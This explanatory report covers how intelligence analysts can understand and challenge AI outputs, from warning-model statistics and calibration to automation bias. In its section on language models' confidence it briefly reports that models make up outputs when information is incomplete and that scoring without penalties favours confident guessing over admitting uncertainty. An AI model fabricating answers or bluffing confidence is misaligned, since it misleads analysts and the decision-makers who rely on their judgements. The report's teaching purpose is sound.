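# Training intelligence analysts to understand and challenge the output of AI models

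## What analysts do and where AI enters their work

Intelligence analysts turn information about the world into judgements that help decision-makers choose what to do. The decision-maker may be a minister, a general planning an operation or an agency tracking a terrorist group. None of them can sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missile sites in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to gather the information and do much of the thinking. *AI and Expertise*, an essay that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published under a counterintelligence analyst's pen name, Martin, describes this as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making".

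Analysts now do part of their sense-making with artificial intelligence (AI) models, which provide alerts, forecasts, summaries and draft judgements. Analysts are responsible for whatever they pass on, so agencies and armed forces have to decide how much their analysts must know about these models and how to teach it.

### From a question to a judgement

Textbooks usually describe the work as a cycle. It starts with tasking, when a decision-maker or a member of staff asks a question. Agencies then collect material from satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and the open press. Specialists translate and sort the material, and analysts compare the pieces and form a judgement. All-source analysts do this with reporting from every kind of source. The last step is dissemination, when the finished product goes to the people who need it, and their reaction tends to raise the next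 question. Real work is less orderly, and some writers would drop the sequence altogether. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a continuous exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time.

Analysts can answer some questions more firmly than others. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), published by the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Where an enemy unit will attack is a puzzle. Analysts look for tanks and radio transmissions, combine what they find, and can later check whether they were right. A country's foreign policy in ten years' time is a mystery, because there is no fact yet for anyone to find.

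With a mystery, and with most puzzles that still lack pieces, the reader needs to know both how likely something is and how well supported that judgement is. Two judgements can give the same likelihood with different support. An analyst may call a coup unlikely because three well-placed officers said so, or because nobody has reported anything from the capital for a month. A minister would be unwise to treat these judgements alike, because the first has better support.

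Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence analysis concerned with detecting an attack, or another harmful event, while it is still in preparation. Analysts work out in advance what an adversary would have to do first, then watch for it. An indication is an observed sign that the event may be in preparation. Suppose an army gathers near a neighbour's border and announces an exercise. Tanks and troops are consistent with both an exercise and an invasion. Supplies of blood for transfusion fit an invasion better, because refrigerated blood keeps for only about six weeks and exercises produce few wounded. A report that the army's field hospitals have received blood is therefore an indication, though not proof, since a government that wants to frighten its neighbour might send the blood for show. A model can also generate an indication, such as an alert that new tents in a satellite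 image look like a field hospital, or a probability that fighting will start within the month.

### What the standards ask of a judgement

American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI established the standards in 2007, revised them in January 2015 and approved them again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive itself, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of "tradecraft", the profession's word for sound working method.

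The first four of those nine rules bear most directly on AI. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They should express uncertainty and explain where it comes from. They should separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and say what happens to the judgement if an assumption is wrong. They should weigh plausible alternative hypotheses and name the indicators that would make each one more or less likely. The other five rules cover relevance to the customer, clear argument, explaining any change from earlier judgements, accuracy, and the use of visual material. The accuracy rule bars analysts from avoiding a difficult judgement merely to lower their risk of being wrong.

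For likelihood, ODNI ties words to numbers. An analyst picks one of the two sets of terms and should not mix them:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
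| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, as distinct from likelihood, describes the basis for a judgement, meaning the amount and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rule. Agency heads must ensure that analysts receive training in these standards every year.

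The British counterpart is the Common Analytical Standards, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains in the Cabinet Office. British analysts also express likelihood on a fixed scale, the "probability yardstick". Unlike the American scale, it leaves gaps between neighbouring bands, and its "likely" covers a slightly different range, about 55 to 75 per cent.

ODNI's directive has no provision on AI, but its first tradecraft rule covers methods as well as sources. An analyst who bases a judgement on a model's output must therefore tell the reader how far to trust the model. The reader can seldom check whether the analyst assessed it. The hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document", according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. A decision-maker who reads "likely" has to trust that someone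 earlier in the process asked where that estimate came from.

### What models hand to analysts

Agencies turned to AI because they collect more than people can read. Dstl describes the problem as volume, variety, velocity and veracity, meaning that a lot of material arrives quickly and in many forms, with little time to establish what is true. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, finds AI in use or under consideration at every level, from tactical to strategic.

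Analysts receive AI output in several forms. The oldest in wide use is probably the detection, a box that software draws on a satellite photograph around something it classifies as an aircraft or a launcher. The consultancy Deloitte reported in 2019 that intelligence agencies were already using AI to label imagery and sort large stores of data. Sorting produces a triage list, which ranks messages or images so that the analyst looks at the most promising first. A conflict forecast comes from a model trained on records of earlier conflicts and gives a probability, for example that fighting will break out in a particular country in the next three months. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produce translations, summaries and draft text. By May 2024 the CIA had built one such tool, Osiris, for the entire US intelligence community (Fortune, 2024).

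Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. George Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, distinguishes AI-facilitated outputs from AI-generated ones. AI-facilitated outputs, such as translations or sorted lists, are results that analysts could in principle have produced themselves, though more slowly and on a smaller scale. AI-generated outputs, such as patterns found across millions of records, are results that analysts could not have produced unaided.

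A facilitated output is easy to check. The analyst or a colleague does part of the task by hand and compares the results. If the software has translated a thousand messages, a linguist can translate thirty of them. Ellison thinks a standing procedure requiring analysts to make this comparison may often be enough, with little extra training.

An analyst cannot make this comparison with a generated output, because no human version exists. The model's reasoning is also hard to follow. The procedure that a machine-learning model builds may be so complex that nobody can say what its result means, except that it is the solution to a calculation. The analyst can still judge whether to trust the result in the circumstances, but that depends on things the screen does not show, such as whether the model learned from data that resemble the present case and whether its output is a description, a prediction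 or a claim about causes. Ellison adds that even the people who build and run such tools commonly overlook these limits.

Two features of intelligence work make this worse. Decision-makers often ask about events without precedent, for which the model may have had nothing relevant to learn from. Ellison also warns that people look less closely at a result that agrees with what they expected, so an error that fits the prevailing view is the most likely to go unnoticed.

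Ellison's essay is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He argues from policy reports and earlier literature, and did not test how well analysts check either kind of output. The distinction is still useful, but it needs care in borderline cases, and he concedes that the two kinds often occur together. A triage list is AI-facilitated, yet an analyst who checks only its top entries learns nothing about an important message at the bottom. A summary of two hundred reports is also AI-facilitated, because an analyst could have written it, but finding what it omits requires reading all two hundred reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The fact that an analyst could have done the work by hand is therefore less reassuring when nobody has time to do it.

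In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems share a task and each affects what the other does. Dstl's researchers emphasise interdependence, with people and machines each doing what they are good at, but admit that the relationship is hard to get right. Some analysts said they felt as if they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". AI literacy means understanding how models work and fail well enough to commission, question and use their output. It does not require being able to build them. Ellison wants it to be a professional baseline for every analyst. Professional military education (PME) is the system of schools and courses that officers and enlisted personnel attend at set points in their careers. It is the obvious place to teach AI literacy to analysts in uniform and to the commanders who read their work.

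### How far use had gone by 2026

The CIA has been the most forthcoming about its plans. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would place AI "co-workers" inside its analytic platforms. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives the details. The tools will help to draft key judgements, edit text for clarity, sort incoming material and flag trends for people to examine. They will also compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, so the same tools may both write a judgement and assess it. Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but predicted that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants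 into all analysis platforms*, which relays a report in Politico. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis expects co-workers on all the platforms within two years.

The speech also included the news in Semafor's headline, that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor described the report as written without human involvement and The Decoder called it "fully autonomous", while Government Executive reported only that AI had generated it. None of the three outlets reported what the document was about, whether anyone reviewed it before it went out, or whether it was accurate. The episode shows that the agency is willing to let a model write a report, but it provides very little evidence about the report's quality.

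In his prepared text for a speech on 30 June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised "smart risks", experiments and corrections along the way (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He argued that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because there is none. He wanted more officers to be as comfortable with lines of code as with human sources, which is much more than Ellison asks of analysts. But he also said that good intelligence needs good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

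In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump had already ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The memorandum also requires testing, and says that commanders, directors and heads of agencies remain accountable for lawful use at every level of command. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War 120 days, which ended on 3 October 2026, to develop and implement a curriculum for national-security personnel on what current AI can and cannot do. The public text sets no minimum level of human involvement in an intelligence judgement. The Pentagon is moving towards less human involvement, at least in targeting. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Bloomberg News, described revised principles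 under which AI could initiate an action while people monitor it, whereas people currently take the first step.

Much less is public about other countries. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, but doesn't say what for. Ellison, drawing on open reporting, finds that such tools are spreading among agencies around the world and are being tested in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He believes that most all-source analysts already use material that AI helped collect or process, and that a growing number have begun to encounter AI-generated output.

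It is harder to show that any of this improves the analysis than officials' speeches imply. Dstl's researchers tried to measure the effect by experiment and found the results less helpful than they had hoped. The armed forces can spare few people for controlled trials, and researchers rarely learn what would have happened if a commander had decided differently. Analysts face the same difficulty in their daily work, because a model's mistake may not come to light for months, if ever. Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop are relying on the person responsible for a judgement to notice the mistake sooner, which that person may not be able to do.

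## The statistics needed to read a model's alert

A model's alert is an indication, and the analyst who receives it has to work out how much it should raise their estimate of the chance of an attack. That depends on how often attacks happen, what share of them the model catches, and how often it raises an alert when no attack is coming. When a model catches 90 per cent of attacks, the share of its alerts that are right can still be far lower than 90 per cent. The two shares are easy to confuse, and an invented example with round numbers shows how far apart they can be.

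### From an alert to a probability

Suppose a model monitors 200 districts for 50 weeks, a total of 10,000 district-weeks. Rebels attack in 100 of them, so the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs, is 1 per cent. The model flags 90 per cent of the district-weeks with an attack. Its false-alarm rate, the share of cases without the event that it flags, is 5 per cent.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
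|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are right, or about 15 per cent, a share statisticians call the positive predictive value. The analyst sees about twelve alerts a week, and on average fewer than two are right. Most are wrong because there are 99 quiet district-weeks for every one with an attack, so the 5 per cent of quiet district-weeks that trigger an alert far outnumber the 90 per cent of those with an attack that do.

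Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. Writing P(attack | alert) for the probability of an attack given an alert, the rule is:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)]

With the figures above, that is 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, which is again about 15 per cent. Here 0.009 is the share of all district-weeks with a correct alert, and 0.0585 is the share with any alert.

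The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the alert, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. The model is 18 times as likely to raise an alert before an attack as in a quiet week (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so an alert multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99. That is again a probability of about 15 per cent. The multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is, whatever the base rate.

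On ODNI's scale, 15 per cent is "very unlikely". An analyst who writes "an attack is likely" from this alert alone is three bands too high. The alert is still useful, because it raises the estimated risk fifteenfold, and a 15 per cent chance of an attack may well justify sending a drone to look. The absence of an alert is also informative, since attacks follow in only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged district-weeks, about 0.1 per cent.

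A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 district-weeks correctly. Software that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate, because when an event is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects the share of cases in which no event occurred.

An analyst's reasoning should start with the base rate. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, compares conflict forecasting with medicine. A pale patient may have a serious illness, but a doctor first considers how often similar patients have that illness. The analyst likewise starts with how often conflict occurs in similar situations, then adjusts that rate for evidence such as troop movements and threats.

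The starting point depends on the size of the area and the length of the period. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, about 40 per cent of the total, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares roughly 55 kilometres across. In an average month of its training data, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the squares had a death from fighting that involved a state. An analyst who applies a country's yearly rate to one district in one month will therefore greatly overestimate the risk.

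### Thresholds and rarer attacks

Many warning models produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold at which the score becomes an alert. Suppose the developers raise the threshold until the model catches 60 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of quiet district-weeks. It now gives 60 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 38 per cent of alerts are right, up from 15 per cent. But it misses 40 attacks instead of 10.

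The lower threshold catches 30 more attacks but raises 396 more false alarms, about 13 for each extra attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Thirteen are a small burden if each one takes an analyst ten minutes with a satellite image, but the higher threshold may be better if each one sends a company of soldiers down a mined road. Statistics cannot settle this choice, so the commander or the agency should make it openly. Otherwise, whoever configured the software makes it for them. The analyst also needs to be told when somebody changes the threshold, because the same red marker on the screen will then stand for a different probability.

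The positive predictive value can also fall sharply even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a ceasefire cuts the number of attacks from 100 to 10. The original model still catches 90 per cent of them, which is 9, and still flags 5 per cent of the quiet district-weeks, of which there are now 9,990. That gives about 500 false alerts, so fewer than 2 per cent of all alerts are right. The same thing happens when an agency buys a model that developers tested in a violent province and uses it in a peaceful one. Even if the catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, analysts have to recalculate the positive predictive value with the local base rate.

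### When a second alert adds something

An analyst with a 15 per cent alert will naturally look for confirmation. Suppose a second model of the same quality also raises an alert for that district and week, and its errors are independent of the first model's. The second model flags 81 of the 90 attacks that the first flagged, and about 25 of the first model's 495 false alerts. Roughly 106 district-weeks therefore have two alerts, and 81 of them, or about 77 per cent, contain an attack. Multiplying the odds after the first alert, 18 to 99, by 18 gives the same result, 324 to 99. If the second model raises no alert, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

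All of this assumes that the two signals are independent, which here means that once we know whether an attack is coming, knowing one signal doesn't help us predict the other. An exact copy of the first model would repeat every alert, right or wrong, so the probability would stay at 15 per cent.

Models that share data fall between these cases. A second model trained on the same incident reports might also catch 90 per cent of attacks and flag 5 per cent of quiet district-weeks overall, but it would make mostly the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats 86 of the first model's 90 correct alerts and 396 of its 495 false ones, the two models are right in 86 of the 482 cases where both raise an alert, about 18 per cent. Its specification sheet would show the same accuracy as an independent model's, but its agreement adds only three percentage points, while an independent model's would add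 more than sixty.

Real conflict forecasts overlap in this way. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes conflictforecast.org, a public website that forecasts violence in more than 170 countries. It takes its record of past deaths from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, as do Mittermaier and colleagues. The website publishes two versions of its forecasts, one based only on the news and the other on both the news and the history of violence. If both versions turn red after the same burst of reporting, the analyst has seen one piece of evidence twice.

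The analyst's own opinion may not be independent either. If the analyst and the model both relied on the report of a truck convoy, their agreement is little evidence that the report is true. The value of a second signal depends on its source. An intercepted order to the rebels' medics would be far better confirmation than an alert from another model trained on the same incident reports.

### Calibration

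Some models give a probability instead of an alert, such as a 20 per cent chance of an attack in a district next week. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An analyst cannot judge it from one forecast, because a 20 per cent chance is compatible with either an attack or a quiet week. The analyst has to collect many 20 per cent forecasts and count how often an attack followed.

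Here are invented results for another model covering the same 10,000 district-weeks:

| Probability the model gave | District-weeks | Attacks expected | Attacks that happened | Share with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 41 | 5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 30 | 20% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |

The model is well calibrated up to 20 per cent and overconfident above that. When it gives 60 per cent, attacks follow in only 40 per cent of cases. An analyst who copied the 60 per cent into a report would describe an attack as "likely" when the record supports "unlikely". An analyst who knows the table can correct for this and use the model's highest forecasts to rank the districts most at risk.

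The number of cases matters when reading such a table. If the model were calibrated at 60 per cent, 20 or fewer attacks in 50 cases would happen less than once in a hundred times, so bad luck is a poor explanation for that result. Two attacks in five cases is also 40 per cent, but a calibrated model would see two or fewer about a third of the time. Commanders act on the highest probabilities, which usually have the fewest cases behind them.

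Calibration is also not enough by itself. A model that gave 1 per cent for every district-week would be perfectly calibrated in this country but useless, because it could not distinguish one district from another.

### When the data change, go missing or mislead

All these figures come from past cases and hold only while new cases resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Voutaz (2025) calls it "concept drift" in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a review for the Swiss defence procurement office. His example is surveillance software that finds objects in thermal images and performs much worse when the season changes, because temperature and humidity alter the images. This happens without any enemy action, and the software gives no sign that conditions differ from those in its training data.

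In the warning model, the rebels could cause a shift. Suppose the model learned that attacks follow radio traffic, and the rebels then switch to couriers. The catch rate falls, perhaps from 90 per cent to 40, while the analyst's screen looks the same. Developers usually respond to a shift by retraining the model on newer data, which takes time and requires enough new cases. Voutaz notes that researchers lack a comprehensive benchmark for how badly drift affects modern models, and that agencies need ways to detect it while a model is in use.

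Analysts can watch for some of it themselves. The invented model normally produces about twelve alerts a week. If it suddenly produces forty, the country may have become more dangerous, or a new sensor may be feeding the model different data. A fall to two alerts is just as suspicious. Analysts can't tell from the count which explanation is right, but a change like this is a reason to ask the people who run the model.

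Missing data are harder to notice because they can look like peace. The Uppsala data record only events, so Mueller and colleagues enter a zero for a country or square where the data programme has coverage but no event on file. This rule is reasonable and hard to avoid, but it means that a massacre no reporter heard about enters the model as a quiet month. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that the events come mostly from news reports, that newsrooms differ in what they consider newsworthy, and that it is hard to establish how much violence goes unreported. Governments also sometimes misrepresent the economic and political statistics that modellers use.

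It is less clear how much harm this does. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that censorship biases the news, but report that two of them, in earlier work, found no obvious failure when the model predicted outbreaks in previously peaceful countries. That result is reassuring about the average country, but it is weaker evidence about a particular district whose telephone network went down on Monday, where the model may show low risk because the reports have stopped.

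An adversary can also manipulate the data a model receives. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists hidden, poisoned and corrupted data among the main technical problems for warning models. People who intend to deceive are also hard to represent in training data. An army could hold the same border exercise every month until a model, and probably the analysts too, learned to treat columns of tanks there as routine. Ordinary error rates do not cover this case because they measure how often a model is wrong when nobody is trying to fool it.

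### Predicting an attack and explaining it

A model can predict attacks well without explaining why they happen. Suppose the strongest predictor in the warning model is the number of army checkpoints in a district. Commanders put checkpoints where they expect trouble, so checkpoints and attacks tend to occur in the same districts. An analyst would badly misread the model by telling the minister that checkpoints provoke attacks and that removing them would reduce the danger.

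In *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, the companion to his essay on confident consumers, Ellison (2026) says every all-source analyst should learn, as a central point, that a model's predictions are better called statistical estimates. The model finds the formula that best reproduces known values in one dataset, then uses it to estimate unknown values in comparable data. The formula gives no interpretable evidence of which variable affects which, or how strongly. He adds that such estimates tend to be more accurate for the average of a group than for any single case in it, which is a problem for analysts because they usually have to judge a single case.

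A factor used to explain war may also do little to predict it. Mueller and colleagues report that changes in commodity prices, prominent in economists' work on the causes of war, contribute little to forecasting when a conflict will break out. The best predictor is usually earlier violence in the same place. Conflict can feed on itself, and *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) suggests that past deaths also stand in for many local conditions that nobody measures, such as a collapsing ceasefire or a police force that has stopped working. Even if the forecast is right, the analyst still has to find out which of these is happening.

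An analyst can use a model's probability to support a statement about how likely an event is, but not one about an enemy's motives or about what would happen if the government sent reinforcements. Those judgements need other evidence, which the analyst should cite separately.

### How accurate conflict forecasts are

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is one of the best-known public systems for forecasting conflict. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) develops it with Uppsala University and publishes new forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. Other researchers use VIEWS as a benchmark, so outsiders have repeatedly scored its forecasts.

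Von der Maase, of PRIO, compared the 2020 version of VIEWS with his own neural network, HydraNet. Both forecast in which squares of Africa, again about 55 kilometres across, deaths would occur in each month from 2016 to 2018. Neither model was trained on data from those months. He used a base rate of about 0.5 per cent.

He reports two scores that an analyst is likely to see elsewhere. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen violent case above a randomly chosen quiet one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For fighting that involves a state, VIEWS scored 0.92, which is high on this scale.

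Average precision is more demanding. To calculate it, the researcher ranks the cases from highest to lowest predicted risk and works down the list. At each violent case, he notes what share of the cases so far were violent, then averages these shares. Average precision is therefore an average of the positive predictive value over many thresholds. Random guessing scores about the same as the base rate, here 0.005. The table also shows a "no-change" forecast, which assumes that the last observed situation will continue.

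| Average precision, 2016–2018 | No change | VIEWS, 2020 version | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting that involves a state | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Fighting between other armed groups | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attacks on civilians | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

For state conflicts, VIEWS did more than fifty times better than guessing and about twice as well as assuming no change. Even so, about 73 per cent of its alerts would have been wrong, averaged over the thresholds. As in the invented example, a model can have a high AUC and still give mostly false alerts because quiet cases vastly outnumber violent ones. For fighting between other armed groups, VIEWS hardly improved on assuming no change.

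On state conflicts, HydraNet was better at putting violent squares near the top of the list, but its probabilities were further from the outcomes. Its Brier score was 0.009, against 0.005 for VIEWS and 0.007 for the no-change forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower is better. An analyst might therefore prefer HydraNet for deciding where to look first and VIEWS for putting a probability in a report.

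The figures come from a working paper and describe an older version of VIEWS, but a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) cites an average precision of 0.277 and an AUC of 0.95 for a VIEWS ensemble on test months from 2015 to 2017. Most of the gain in average precision came from adding the history of conflict, which raised it from 0.049 for a basic VIEWS model to 0.225. Everything else the developers added raised it by only about 0.05 more.

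Newer models do only slightly better than simple benchmarks. Mittermaier and colleagues tested theirs on each year from 2018 to 2023 and, with few exceptions, beat forecasts derived from conflict history by small margins. They use a simulation to argue that the improvements are real but hidden by the huge number of quiet squares. Their models give a range of possible death counts with probabilities attached, instead of a single expected number. This is a more honest way to forecast, because they consider a single number for one place and month almost certain to be at least slightly wrong.

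Accuracy also declines the further ahead a model forecasts. In von der Maase's tests on state conflicts, HydraNet's average precision fell from about 0.6 at the start to below 0.25 by the end of the three years. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses a six-month horizon, on the grounds that three months may be too short for a warning system and twelve is probably too long for this kind of forecasting to be reliable. An analyst should therefore ask for the model's accuracy at the relevant horizon.

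### Outbreaks, surprises and small numbers

These models learn mostly from earlier violence, so they perform best where decision-makers least need a forecast. PRIO reported that VIEWS's highest forecasts of battle deaths in 2026 were for Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Few ministers would have needed a model to predict this for Ukraine. Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same complaint about models that rate Denmark stable and Niger unstable.

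Mueller and colleagues call predicting an outbreak in a country without recent violence the "hard problem". They find that news reports help most with this task. Their forecasts exclude invasions of one country by another, so a low figure on their website is not evidence that an invasion is unlikely. In their forecasts, "any violence" means at least one death, while "armed conflict" means 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, which is 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. An analyst has to check which event a probability refers to before passing it on.

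Predicting when a war will start is harder than predicting where. The conditions that make a country prone to war, such as poverty or weak institutions, change slowly, so they cannot explain why fighting would start in March rather than October. Voutaz observes that conflicts often stay at low intensity for a long time before a sudden event, which current methods struggle to predict. Human analysts have much the same weakness. In *The Limits of Prediction*, Bobby W. (2019), a CIA analyst, says that his profession forecasts well when trends continue and very badly when they break. He cites a 1983 review for the agency's director, which found "prejudice toward continuity" in its worst estimates. If a model also projects existing trends forward, it and the analyst may therefore agree and both be wrong.

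Rare events also leave few cases to test a model on. If a model caught 90 of 100 attacks, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 82 to 95 per cent. If it caught 4 of the 5 coups in its test period, the interval runs from about 28 to 99 per cent, so a supplier's claim of "80 per cent of coups detected" would hardly distinguish a good model from a poor one. For an event that has never happened, such as a particular country's first use of a nuclear weapon, testers cannot measure a catch rate and can only count false alarms.

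Weather forecasters are in a better position because a cyclone is an extreme version of ordinary storms, which meteorologists know a great deal about. Rare political events have more varied causes, as Balakrishnan and colleagues explain. They found that most conflict datasets hold dozens or hundreds of cases, when tens of thousands would be desirable. After reviewing the literature and interviewing officials, academics and companies, they concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably and consistently. They were more hopeful about using AI to track the conditions that make conflict likely and to work out what might follow once a crisis has begun.

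The same report mentions one company's reportedly accurate prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A success like that is worth following up, but it is only one alert, and to judge the system an analyst would also need to know how many invasions it predicted that did not happen.

Even a complete record can mislead if people acted on the warnings. Suppose the army reinforces a district after an alert and the rebels call off their attack. The table will count the alert as false, although it may have prevented the attack. Ellison warns about such self-defeating prophecies and about self-fulfilling ones, and adds that some correct predictions are luck. Agencies should therefore record how people responded to each alert as well as whether the attack took place.

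### Why a language model's confidence is not an error rate

The warning model has a known record. A language model's summary or draft judgement usually reaches the analyst without one, and its wording can hide this difference. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next word, given the words so far, so the probabilities it works with are about text. It produces the number in "there is a 70 per cent chance of a coup" in the same way, and its developers and users may not have checked how often coups followed when it gave that figure before.

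Fluency is an especially poor guide to accuracy. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, because it writes both in the intelligence-report style it learned in training. Human authors often hesitate or become vague when they know little, and readers learn to notice, but a language model's text may lack that clue. Voutaz calls generative AI "peremptory" because it always delivers a result. He also notes that developers trained large models on web text of unverified quality, and that models trained on older facts give outdated suggestions about current events. Ellison describes tools making up outputs when the information they need is incomplete or inconclusive.

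The way developers score a model can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses will never score lower than one that answers "I don't know", and will usually score higher. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Developers who train or select models on a test without this penalty will favour confident guesses.

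A language model's stated confidence could still be well calibrated, but an agency needs to measure this, in the same way as for the warning model. Suppose linguists and analysts check 200 statements about the agency's own reporting, to each of which the model attached 90 per cent confidence. If 180 are correct, the stated confidence matched the model's accuracy on this task. If 150 are correct, the accuracy was only 75 per cent, and analysts should read "90 per cent" as 75 per cent until somebody repeats the test.

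A calibration result applies only to the kind of task tested. A model that is well calibrated on the contents of Russian newspapers may be overconfident about slang in intercepted communications or about next year's elections. Forecasting tests need questions whose answers became known only after the developers finished collecting training data. Otherwise, the training data may contain the answers and inflate the model's score. Each new version of the model needs a new test.

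Asking the model whether it is sure does not replace any of this. Its second answer comes from the same training and usually the same documents as the first, so it can repeat the same mistakes, like the second warning model. Checking the documents gives the analyst a much more independent signal.

These points matter most when software drafts the judgement, as the CIA plans for its AI co-workers to do. If a language model writes "likely" and the analyst keeps the word, the analyst needs a reason beyond the model's wording for choosing that band of ODNI's scale.

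## Why some analysts defer to models and others dismiss them

Suppose a language model's draft says that an attack is "likely", and two analysts review it without checking how often the model is right. One keeps the word because it came from a model. Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The other deletes the word for the same reason. This is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though its accuracy warrants using it.

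Whether relying on a model counts as automation bias, or rejecting it as algorithm aversion, depends on the model's accuracy. It is sensible to ignore a model that does no better than guessing, or to rely on a well-tested translation tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation makes a similar distinction between misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion.

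Most of the recent experiments on these errors tested doctors. Like analysts, doctors form judgements from incomplete evidence and are accountable for them. But doctors usually find out sooner whether they were right, and they don't face adversaries trying to mislead their diagnosis. Studies of intelligence professionals consist mainly of interviews. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reported an experiment with 32 intelligence analysts, but it tested whether they could recognise AI-generated images, not how they treated a model's advice.

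### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can follow or reject it:

| | Analyst follows it | Analyst rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The model helps | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | The analyst catches the error |

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. An analyst's general level of trust in a model does not show whether they do this. Suppose a model drafts 100 judgements, of which 80 are right. Anna accepts the 80 right ones and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben also accepts 80, but he cannot tell which are right, so on average he accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. In a survey, both might report the same level of trust in the model.

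Ben's supervisor might tell him to trust the model more, or less. With no better way to choose between drafts, he would get these results:

| Drafts Ben accepts | Wrong drafts accepted | Right drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 80 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 |

If Ben trusts the model more, he will reject fewer correct drafts but accept more wrong ones. If both errors do equal harm, he would do best to accept every draft, which is a problem for an agency that relies on him as a safeguard. He needs a way to tell which drafts are wrong.

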